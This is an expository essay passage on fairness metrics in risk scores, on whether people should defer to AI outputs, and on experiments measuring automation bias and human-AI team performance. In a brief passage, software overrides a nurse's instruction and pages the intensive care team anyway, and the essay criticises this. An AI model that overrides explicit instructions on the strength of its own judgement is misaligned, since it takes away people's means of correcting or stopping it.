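In a group of *N* people, *N* × *p* reoffend, and the score correctly rates *N* × *p* × (1 − *m*) of them high-risk. For every *V* correct high-risk ratings there are 1 − *V* false ones. Dividing the number of false ones by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives

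false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *V*) ÷ *V*] × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same predictive value and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table uses a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 for two imaginary groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 300 | 120 |
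| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 200 | 80 |
| High-risk ratings that are right | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The predictive value is the same for both groups, so a judge who uses it to interpret a high rating will find no difference between them. But defendants who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high rating in one group as in the other, and they will care more about that chance than about the predictive value.

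The result follows from arithmetic, so it applies to a judge's hunches as well as to software, however sophisticated the algorithm. The only exceptions are when the groups have equal base rates or the scores produce no false positives. Greater accuracy can still narrow the gap. With a predictive value of 0.9 and the same miss rate, the false positive rates would be about 6.7% and 1.7%.

Chouldechova analysed data from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended by COMPAS's definition. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping the predictive values equal would make the score miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Using a different threshold for each group can equalise both kinds of error, but a high-risk rating would then mean something different depending on the defendant's race.

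These results don't show which quantity ought to be equal. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and Jacobs and Wallach likewise read the dispute as one about values, which the mathematics had partly hidden from the people it affected. The consequences of a high rating also matter. If a high rating added a year to a prison sentence, non-reoffenders would serve an average of 0.4 extra years in one imaginary group and 0.1 in the other. If it led to a place on a helpful programme, the same difference would favour the group with more false positives.

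The formula also does not show whether a score is biased. Unequal false positive rates can result from different base rates alone, so they do not prove that the developers treated anyone unfairly. Equal predictive values do not prove fairness either, because the base rates count arrests, not all reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people in the data may have reoffended without getting caught. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the recorded base rates will differ even if the groups behave alike. The formula does not justify errors that a better model would avoid, such as those a lender's software makes when it treats a small group's patterns as noise.

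### Assumptions about what nobody can observe

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) ask what assumptions about the world any method for making decisions fair needs in order to work. They distinguish the real traits that matter for a decision from the data used to describe people. A college may want to admit applicants with ability and perseverance, but it only has their test scores, school grades and perhaps a questionnaire. They define a decision process as fair if people whose real traits are similar get similar decisions. Since nobody can observe these traits directly, a college that wants to be fair has to make assumptions about them.

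Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that differences in the data closely match real differences. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups hardly differ in the real traits, so any large gap between them in the data has some other cause.

Suppose one group of applicants averages 600 on an admissions test and another averages 550. The college could see these same scores whether or not the groups differ in ability. If the scores reflect ability accurately, the college should treat applicants with similar scores similarly, and evening out the admission rates would be unfair to better applicants. If the groups are in fact equal in ability, admitting people by score discriminates against the second group, and evening out the rates corrects this. Friedler and colleagues prove that each method achieves its aim under its own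 assumption, and argue that it goes wrong under the other.

"Untestable" is slightly too strong a word for these assumptions. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American candidates, which is evidence that those scores should not be taken at face value. A college could also check whether applicants with equal scores later got equal grades. But grades are also observations, which a biased marker could distort. More evidence can make an assumption more or less credible without comparing the data with the real traits. Methods for balancing one measure of fairness against another have the same limit. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) proposes one such method and acknowledges that it works on the observed data and does not undo the harm from biased measurement.

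"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim. A college might believe that the groups' current abilities differ, but that the difference comes from bad schools and should not count against anyone. Friedler and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same under either reading. The distinction matters a great deal for trustworthiness, because evidence about ability could undermine the factual claim but is irrelevant to the moral one. Someone who saw only the college's software could not tell which claim the college relied on.

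Friedler and colleagues also prove that yes-or-no decisions cannot be perfectly fair by their definition, even with accurate data. Wherever the cut-off falls, some people just above it will be almost identical to people just below it. On the ward, a patient who scores 31 gets a visit and one who scores 29 does not.

### How far the two conditions can be assessed separately

The hospital could largely separate the prediction from the value judgment by stating that the score is the percentage chance of a transfer to intensive care within a day, and that a threshold of 30 treats a miss as about 2.3 times as bad as a wasted visit. Statisticians could then test the percentages without judging the ratio, which patients could dispute without knowing any statistics.

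Purves, Sturm and Madock call for such openness in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a trustworthy system must be competent at its task and responsive to the morally important facts of its setting, and that there must be public evidence of both. Without that evidence, a patient who was failing, was scored at 25% and got no visit could not tell whether the prediction or the threshold was at fault.

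The separation is incomplete because the value judgements have to come first. Before anyone can test whether a percentage is right or whether a score is equally good for two groups, someone has to decide what it is a percentage of and what "equally good" means. Data can then settle much of the rest, except for assumptions about traits that nobody can observe.

How far values can be separated from assumptions also depends on what the system shows people. If the nurse's screen shows 30%, she needs the percentage to be about right, and she can apply her own view of how bad a miss would be. If it shows only "no visit needed", she will conclude that a visit is not worth making. That is true only if she would accept the cost ratio behind the threshold, so the ratio has become one of the system's assumptions. Even a perfectly accurate model could then mislead her if she and the hospital disagree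 about how many wasted visits are acceptable to save one patient's life.

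## Arguments over letting an output replace a person's judgement

A nurse who treats a score of 6 as advice can still call the intensive care team because the patient's skin is clammy. If the score alone determines whether the team is called, her observation has no effect. Philosophers disagree about whether greater accuracy is enough to justify replacing her judgement with the score.

### Three kinds of override

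An output can override a person's judgement in three ways:

- By rule: somebody decides in advance that the output has the final say. The hospital tells the intensive care team to come only for scores above 30.
- By habit: a person has the power to decide but always follows the output. The nurse may call the team about anyone, but she only ever calls about patients who score above 30.
- Against instructions: the system does something that a person has told it not to do. The nurse cancels a call-out because the patient has asked not to go to intensive care, and the software pages the team anyway.

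An override by rule is fairly easy to find because somebody had to make the rule, but an override by habit is harder to spot because the official policy is still that a person decides. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, notes that COMPAS, the reoffending score, was never meant to stand alone but has often done so in practice. A high rate of agreement with a score doesn't prove that habit has replaced judgement, since a nurse who follows the score every time may have thought about each patient and agreed. The score has replaced her judgement only if she would have followed it even when she saw a good reason not to.

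Some apparent cases of disobedience are overrides by rule. A drug pump that refuses to give ten times the maximum dose goes against the nurse's instruction, but the hospital set that limit beforehand. If nobody with authority gave the software the power to override an instruction, its accuracy is a poor defence for doing so. The nurse who cancelled the call-out acted on the patient's wishes, and a better prediction of his decline is no reason to ignore them. Software that disregards instructions also takes away people's main way of stopping it when its assumptions fail. Overrides by rule and by habit are more controversial, because the person may be worse at the task than the software.

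### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski, building on Joseph Raz's work on authority, holds that the verdict of a genuine authority should replace your own reasons about the question, a view known as pre-emption. The main argument for it is that if the authority has a better track record than you, you will do best by adopting its conclusion every time. If you also weigh your own reasons, you will sometimes reach a different conclusion, and more often than not you will then be wrong.

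Jennifer Lackey and others defend a total-evidence view, on which you weigh the authority's verdict together with everything else you know. The verdict may count for much more than your own reasons, but it doesn't replace them. Lackey worries that pre-emption would leave people who grew up trusting a bad authority unable to see that it is bad, because they would have set aside the reasons that might have made them doubt it.

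*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this dispute to AI systems that are much better placed than their users to find the truth about some subject. Lange thinks three objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. First, any authority may have missed something that a layperson knows, but an AI system's excellent record encourages people to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Second, human experts can reveal that they are unreliable by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but an AI system may give no such warning. Third, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output loses her reasons without gaining new ones.

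Lange therefore proposes that people defer to such a system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if any of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

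The nurse could appeal to the fourth condition, because the ward's software receives no information about clammy skin. People disbelieved the Thule missile alarm partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and they could appeal to the same condition.

Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, but a user who finds that none of the conditions holds defers to the system, so in practice it works much like pre-emption with exceptions. Someone who favours pre-emption could probably accept the first two conditions, since these concern whether the system is an authority on the question. The main disagreement is over the fourth, because it lets users weigh their own reasons. It is also easy to abuse, since almost any doctor can think of something about a patient that the software did not consider, and most of these things will not matter.

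The first condition is hard to apply when nobody knows what the system assumes. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal they cannot see. A classifier with a high reported success rate labels it a dog. But the classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. A wolf photographed on grass is outside its domain, and the would-be owner cannot know this.

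Babushkina concludes that people have a duty to assess an output as a reason before they act on it, and that being willing to take the blame afterwards is not enough. If the would-be owner can't find other evidence that the animal is a dog, they should either not adopt it or accept that they are risking their family's safety. This advice is sensible when the animal might be a wolf, but it is less helpful when waiting is also dangerous, as it is on the ward. Lange puts more of the burden on developers, who would have to show sustained accuracy, keep checking it and give users a way to notice when one of the conditions holds. Lange thinks few current systems meet this standard, though some narrow medical-imaging systems come close.

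### What a disagreement is worth

A simple calculation helps to show when a person should give way. Suppose a doctor and a system each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients. The doctor is right 80% of the time and the system 90%. Their errors are independent, which means that the doctor is no more likely than usual to be wrong about the patients whom the system gets wrong. On average:

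- both are right about 72 patients (0.8 × 0.9)
- only the system is right about 18 (0.2 × 0.9)
- only the doctor is right about 8 (0.8 × 0.1)
- both are wrong about 2 (0.2 × 0.1)

They disagree about 26 patients, and the system is right about 18 of those, or 69%. In general, if the doctor's accuracy is *d* and the system's is *s*, the chance that the system is right when they disagree is

*s* × (1 − *d*) ÷ [*s* × (1 − *d*) + *d* × (1 − *s*)]

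A doctor who knows only these figures should therefore accept the system's answer, but with less confidence than its 90% record alone would justify. The two views of deference may differ here, because she would be 90% confident if she discarded her own reasons but 69% confident if she kept them, assuming that yes and no are equally common and each party is equally accurate about both. If a treatment is worth giving only when the diagnosis is at least 80% likely, she would give it at 90% but order another test at 69%. A doctor needs to know both which answer to accept and how confident to be in it, though defenders of pre-emption could say that their view is only about the first.

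Now suppose the doctor can see that a patient falls outside the system's assumptions, perhaps because he has a rare condition that was missing from its training data. The system's accuracy for such patients is 60%, while hers is still 80%. Out of every 100 of them, only the system is right for 12 and only the doctor is right for 32. When they disagree, the system is now right 27% of the time, so she should trust her own judgement. The system's output may look the same as it does for other patients, but she can tell that its usual record does not apply, so she contributes something even though she is less accurate overall.

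She may also know when her own judgement is more reliable. Suppose she feels sure about half her patients and is right about 95% of them, but is right about only 65% of the rest. Her average is still 80%. If the system is right 90% of the time in both groups, she will be right 90% of the time by always following it, and 92.5% of the time by following it except when she feels sure. But if she is right 80% of the time whether or not she feels sure, making that exception lowers her accuracy to 85%. The track-record argument is therefore convincing for people who cannot tell their good judgements from their bad ones, and much less so for people who can.

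All of this assumes that the doctor's errors are independent of the system's, which is often unrealistic. The doctor and the system may rely on the same out-of-date breathing rate. The system may have learned from diagnoses by doctors who trained where she did. She may have seen its answer before making up her mind. The next table keeps their accuracies at 80% and 90% but varies how often both are wrong together.

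| Patients both get wrong, out of 100 | Disagreements | System right when they disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 18 of 26 (69%) | 72 of 74 (97%) |
| 6 | 18 | 14 of 18 (78%) | 76 of 82 (93%) |
| 10 | 10 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |

When the system is more accurate than the person, the more their errors overlap, the more often the system is right when they disagree. Overlap is therefore not in itself a reason to defer to the system. For patients who don't fit the system's assumptions, more overlap makes the system right less often in disagreements. If both were wrong about 15 of those 100 patients instead of 8, the system would be right in only 5 of 30 disagreements, or 17%.

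Overlapping errors also make agreement less reassuring. In the bottom row, the doctor and the system are right 89% of the time when they agree, slightly worse than the system's overall record, so her agreement gives no extra reason to believe its answer. People who have a doctor check a system usually hope that she will catch its mistakes, but in this case she would never catch one.

*When the Algorithm Speaks First* argues that an algorithm's errors affect whole groups of patients in every institution that uses it, whereas a clinician's errors tend to be particular to that clinician. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital with the same algorithm may therefore get the same mistake.

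### When doctors and software disagree

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, argue that using such algorithms involves trade-offs and does not simply improve clinicians' decisions. They discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with about the same confidence. The dermatologist must decide how much weight to give the algorithm without knowing how it reached its answer. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring would seem reasonable, since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. This is a fair reason to take the algorithm seriously, but it has probably also learned some of the experts' mistakes, and it could agree with experts and still be wrong about the lesion.

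It is also unclear how to weigh the two opinions. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes adding the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescaling them as one option. If the dermatologist thinks there is a 20% chance of melanoma and the algorithm gives 90%, the result is 55%. A calculation that assumes independent errors and even starting odds would give 69%. Both methods count as weighing all the evidence, so the total-evidence view does not by itself determine what to believe. Clinicians may use neither method in practice. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study, some participants likened AI to a colleague with more expertise and others to a peer or a less expert one. They would presumably give the same output different weights.

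Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, doubt that software can take the place of a colleague. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see that they need more tests. Software does not respond to a doctor's reasons, and Kempt and Nagel argue that even the methods for interpreting its outputs do not supply the kind of reasons a colleague would give. The doctor therefore can't confirm the output, but the burden of proof falls on her if she rejects it.

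Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The doctor and the software each make a diagnosis. If the two agree, no further step is needed, but if they conflict, another doctor gives a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel compare the software to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with you and then dies before explaining why. You could not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because nobody could then answer for it, but you would have good reason to ask someone else.

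The rule does well under favourable assumptions. If the second doctor is also right 80% of the time, makes independent errors and settles each of the 26 disagreements, about 93 of the 100 patients get the right answer, compared with 90 if the first doctor always followed the software. But the rule gives more right answers than always following the software only if the second doctor is right in more than 69% of disagreements, and doctors with similar training may well make similar mistakes. If the second doctor always sided with the first, the hospital would pay for 26 extra opinions and only 80 patients would get the right answer.

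The rule also doesn't catch wrong diagnoses on which the doctor and the software agree. With independent errors, two patients in 100 get a wrong diagnosis that nobody rechecks, compared with ten in the bottom row of the table. A hospital could partly address this by also sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second doctor, which would show how often the doctor and the software are wrong together.

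Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object to using any single procedure when a doctor and the software disagree, whether deferring to the software, overruling it or asking someone else. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of internal bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor, Parker, recommends no treatment and close monitoring. Treatment lowers the danger from the clot but increases the risk of bleeding, and medical guidelines do not settle which option is better for this patient.

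In this example, the software bases its recommendation on stable and otherwise healthy patients who did best on a full dose, which looks like a doubtful comparison for someone with kidney disease. The patient has also told Parker about a bad experience with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the software's assumptions fit the patient and partly about how much weight to give the patient's fear. Pozzi and colleagues point out that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses, and that the doctor and the software may both be partly right. The 69% figure would not help Parker much, because it applies to questions with a correct answer.

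People should find out what a disagreement is about before deciding who wins it, but a hospital also needs a procedure it can follow on a busy night. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* considers several and finds a drawback in each. Letting the algorithm decide is quick and consistent but may neglect the patient's circumstances, while consulting a second doctor takes time and money. Patients can take part in the decision, but they can't reasonably be asked to choose between two experts when they can't assess either. This objection applies mainly to questions of fact. Parker's patient can't tell whether the software has estimated the risk correctly, but is probably the best person to say how bad another bleed would be.

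### Why accuracy may not be enough

Susienka argues that something is lost when AI makes certain decisions, even if it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. People are owed what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect simply because they are persons. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves a decision by someone who appreciates what it will do to their life and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. In Susienka's view, software can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

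The argument mainly concerns people whose roles already give them duties. A doctor owes her own patients something she does not owe strangers, and a judge has duties to the defendant in the courtroom. If either merely reports an output, they have not made the judgement their role requires. Susienka thinks this also harms the person who hands over the decision. A judge who has to apply a law to a particular defendant keeps facing the question of whether it is a good law, and could lose the habit of asking if she handed the decision over.

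Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones. The argument still allows software in these decisions, since a doctor can read an output, consider whether it suits the patient and endorse it as her own judgement. But it counts against letting outputs override human judgement by rule or by habit, because in both cases nobody endorses the decision for the particular person affected.

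Susienka overstates a supporting claim in saying that statistics about similar people reveal nothing about an individual case. If a patient's score rises from 6 to 30, the nurse has a reason to check on him, and doctors used statistics this way long before AI. The argument about respect does not need this claim.

The objection that human decision-makers often fail to show this respect is harder to answer. A judge with 40 cases to hear before lunch may hardly look at the defendant. Susienka could reply that this judge is neglecting a duty, whereas software has no such duty to neglect, but that difference may be little comfort to the defendant. A right to a human decision would also achieve little if the human always agreed with the software, and Susienka doubts that human reviewers would often reverse AI decisions, citing a Council of Europe study in which Karen Yeung warns that they may be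 reluctant to intervene. They could then become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system that they only partly control.

A related argument is that somebody has to be responsible for each decision. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* holds that clinicians can't transfer their accountability to a system incapable of ethical judgement. Most authors covered by the review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* likewise expect doctors to remain responsible when they delegate tasks to AI. This keeps responsibility in one place, but it can be unfair to a doctor who was unable to check the output and afraid to reject it.

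Kempt and Nagel consider the reply that societies already handle this problem with medicines. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and there are rules about compensating patients who suffer side effects. The law could similarly make a hospital or supplier pay for an AI system's mistakes. That would deal with much of the liability problem, but it would not give patients anyone who could explain why the decision was right for them, an explanation Susienka thinks doctors owe.

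Being able to contest a decision matters for similar reasons. The man who scored 6 might object that the breathing rate is hours old, that the software was trained on data from patients unlike him, or that setting the threshold at 30 puts too little value on his life. The first two objections are about assumptions and the third is about values. All three could be valid even if the software has a good accuracy figure. To contest the decision properly, he would need to know what it was based on and to reach someone with the power to change it.

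A right to contest is less demanding than a right to a human decision, because software could decide first and a person could reconsider on request. The right to contest would also help make the system more accurate, since complaints may reveal assumptions that its developers never noticed. But it suits a rejected loan application, which the applicant can challenge later, better than urgent medical care, where the patient may be too ill to appeal. People who are confused, frightened or short of time are also the least likely to object, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the decisions are good.

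### The harm of refusing a better system

Kempt and Nagel also give the case for using accurate systems before questions about responsibility are settled. If software detects melanoma or early breast cancer better than doctors do, refusing to use it means accepting worse diagnoses only because nobody has worked out a proper procedure. In the calculation above, a doctor who ignored the system would be wrong about 20 patients in 100, and one who always followed it would be wrong about 10.

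Those extra patients have dignity too, and the doctor's duties to them surely include getting the diagnosis right. They are easy to overlook because nobody can say in advance who they will be. Even afterwards, a patient with a missed cancer may never learn that the hospital turned down software that would have found it, while patients who never speak to a human decision-maker know what they are missing. Defenders of a right to a human decision therefore need to say how many extra errors they would accept to preserve it, and "none" is hard to reconcile with the importance they give that right.

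Susienka accepts some of this. AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for example when the alternative is a long delay. Someone from a group that courts have historically treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and Susienka would not prevent this. If the point of a human decision is respect for the person it affects, it makes sense to let that person waive it. But they should have a real choice, and they would not have one if the human decision took a year longer.

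The argument from harm is a strong reason not to ignore an accurate system, but a weaker reason to give it the final say. The doctor who followed the system except when she felt sure did better than one who always followed it, provided that she was right more often than the system in those cases. If doctors' exceptions turn out to be mostly mistakes, allowing them will lead to more deaths, and a rule of always following the system may be better. Whether they are mostly mistakes is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tasks.

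The case for replacing a person's judgement is most persuasive where people agree on what counts as a good outcome, someone has tested the system on similar patients, and there is little time to think. A rule that sends the intensive care team out for high scores may well meet these conditions. A rule that stops the team from coming for low scores is harder to defend, because it leaves out what the nurse can see and imposes the hospital's view of how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to save a life. The case is weaker still for a prison sentence, or for Parker's patient, where people disagree partly about what matters.

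### Four changes to look for in practice

According to these arguments, four things may change when an output replaces a person's judgement. An organisation may not notice any of these changes, especially if the replacement is habitual.

When an output replaces a person's judgement, the system's false assumptions may go unchecked. The nurse's observations can contradict the score while it is only advice. If they can't affect what happens, she has less reason to make them, and Lange warns that experts who always defer may lose the ability to spot a mistake. Overriding people's judgement can also prevent evidence of errors from emerging. A bank that refuses everyone with a low credit score never finds out which of them would have repaid. One question is therefore whether anyone still collects information that could prove the system wrong and acts on it.

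The purpose may shrink to the system's target, meaning whatever the system predicts or maximises. Trufanova (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, quotes the philosopher Natalia Yastreb's observation that a tool meant to help with a task can begin to change the task. The hospital set up its intensive care team to help patients who are getting worse. If the team comes only for high scores, and the score predicts transfers to intensive care rather than deterioration, the team's job has become responding to probable transfers. A nurse with discretion can make up for the difference between the purpose and the target. One sign that she no longer does is that managers judge the team by how it responds to scores rather than by how patients fared.

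The affected person may have to disprove the output. Kempt and Nagel describe how the burden of proof moves to a doctor who disagrees with the software. If the doctor gives way, the burden can move to the patient, who has less expertise and usually can't see the data. To see who bears the burden in a dispute, one can ask who has to produce evidence first and what happens if neither side has any. If the output stands by default, the patient bears the consequences of an error in the system's records.

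Responsibility may become unclear. Trufanova gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan application because an algorithmic model has already rejected it, leaving the applicant with nobody to blame. The bank's employee can point to the model, its developers can say that they only supplied a prediction, and the managers can say that an employee made the decision. Responsibility can be clearer with an override by rule, because whoever made the rule can answer for it. With an override by habit, people may sign every decision without anyone being able to explain them. A useful test is to ask the person who signed what would have led them to decide differently.

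## Experiments and surveys on how people use AI advice

A nurse who always follows the ward's score may believe that she would reject it if it were wrong. Researchers can test such beliefs by deliberately putting mistakes into the advice people receive and measuring how often they follow the mistaken advice. Judges and caseworkers also override scores in real cases, but nobody controls which of those scores are wrong.

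### Whether people notice a wrong output

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could use ordinary medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the patients. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

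Three reviewers, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six patients, but the second group's advice was flawed for only three of them. If that group did as well as the first on the three patients with sound advice, it must have scored about 62% on the other three.

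These doctors were well placed to catch the errors because they had the whole case in front of them. A nurse is much less likely to notice that someone copied a breathing rate forward from an earlier entry, because nothing on her screen would show it. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

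Radiologists had shown a similar weakness in a 2023 experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast scans. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, though the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to believe in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

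| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are much larger than the doctors' 14 points, but the two experiments measured different things. The doctors could earn marks for good reasoning even with the wrong diagnosis, and half the advice in the flawed group was sound. Dratsch and colleagues also compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each fall may come from losing a helpful hint. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's treatment depended on these readings.

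In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, it suggests that software can mislead people when it raises no alarm, and the ward software raises none when a failing patient scores 6.

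False alarms may be easier for experts to reject, because they point to something experts can inspect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experience gives complete protection, but it does suggest that some readers don't follow the software blindly.

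People don't seem to be more gullible about advice from AI than about advice from humans. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Why researchers separate reliance from trust

Researchers used to study these problems mostly by asking people how much they trusted a system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain that many now measure behaviour as well, because a trust rating does not show whether someone tells correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. They reviewed 22 experiments on this behaviour, which is called "appropriate reliance".

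Suppose the ward's software gives the right answer for 80 of 100 patients, and two nurses each accept 80 of its 100 answers. The first nurse accepts all 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. The second accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, which is what she could expect if she chose at random. Both nurses agree with the software equally often and might give it the same rating on a questionnaire, but the second over-relies on it by accepting 16 wrong answers and under-relies on it by rejecting 16 right ones.

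Experimenters can count these errors only if they know the right answers. They can know them when the task is finding tumours, but not in a case like that of Parker's patient, whose best treatment depended partly on how much he or she feared another bleed. Appropriate reliance therefore mostly measures how well people cope when the assumptions condition fails. A nurse who always followed an accurate prediction would get a perfect score even if the hospital had set the threshold to save money in a way that harmed patients.

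The experiments are also limited because 20 of the 22 used novices as participants and seven simulated the AI. People who do a task every day may have learned which outputs to doubt, though the mammography experiment suggests that this knowledge helps only to a limited extent.

### Whether people and AI do better together

If people could reliably tell right AI outputs from wrong ones, a person working with AI should outperform either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined results from 106 experiments to see whether this happens. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide little evidence about today's language models, but they are still the usual starting point.

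Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On average, an organisation would therefore have got more accurate results by using only the better of the two.

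The results behind this average vary widely by task. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people with the AI were right 69% of the time. When the task was to identify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Across all the experiments, combining people and AI led to gains where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and losses where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

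Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule an AI system. This is plausible and fits the calculation in which a doctor gained by following the system except when she felt sure. It also means that the people who most need a system's help may be the worst at noticing its mistakes.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated successor to the 2024 analysis, found similar results across far more experiments and many newer systems. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). This loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, which requires the AI to have also done the task alone.

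People can also do badly by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only ordinary references scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score matters less than the finding that access to an accurate system did not make doctors much more accurate.

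Open-ended tasks may be different. Vaccaro and colleagues found a small but not statistically significant gain when people and AI created something together. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups of people and AI agents scored 87.8 on a creative search task, compared with 72.8 for groups that combined two different AI models and about 65 for groups with only one. But creative tasks often let people keep the parts they like and discard the rest, which a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient can't do.

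Nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis left the final decision to a person. The analysis compared only the kinds of performance that the researchers scored, on cases where the AI's accuracy was already known. An organisation that let the AI make the final decision on tasks where it performed better would be assuming that its own cases were similar to those in the experiments, and that the affected people wanted only accuracy.

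### Trials in which AI helped

The best evidence that AI can help in real decisions comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do.

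To check whether radiologists with AI missed more of the dangerous cancers, the completed results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, counted cancers found between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which shows that the AI group did no worse but not that it did better. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so radiologists with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

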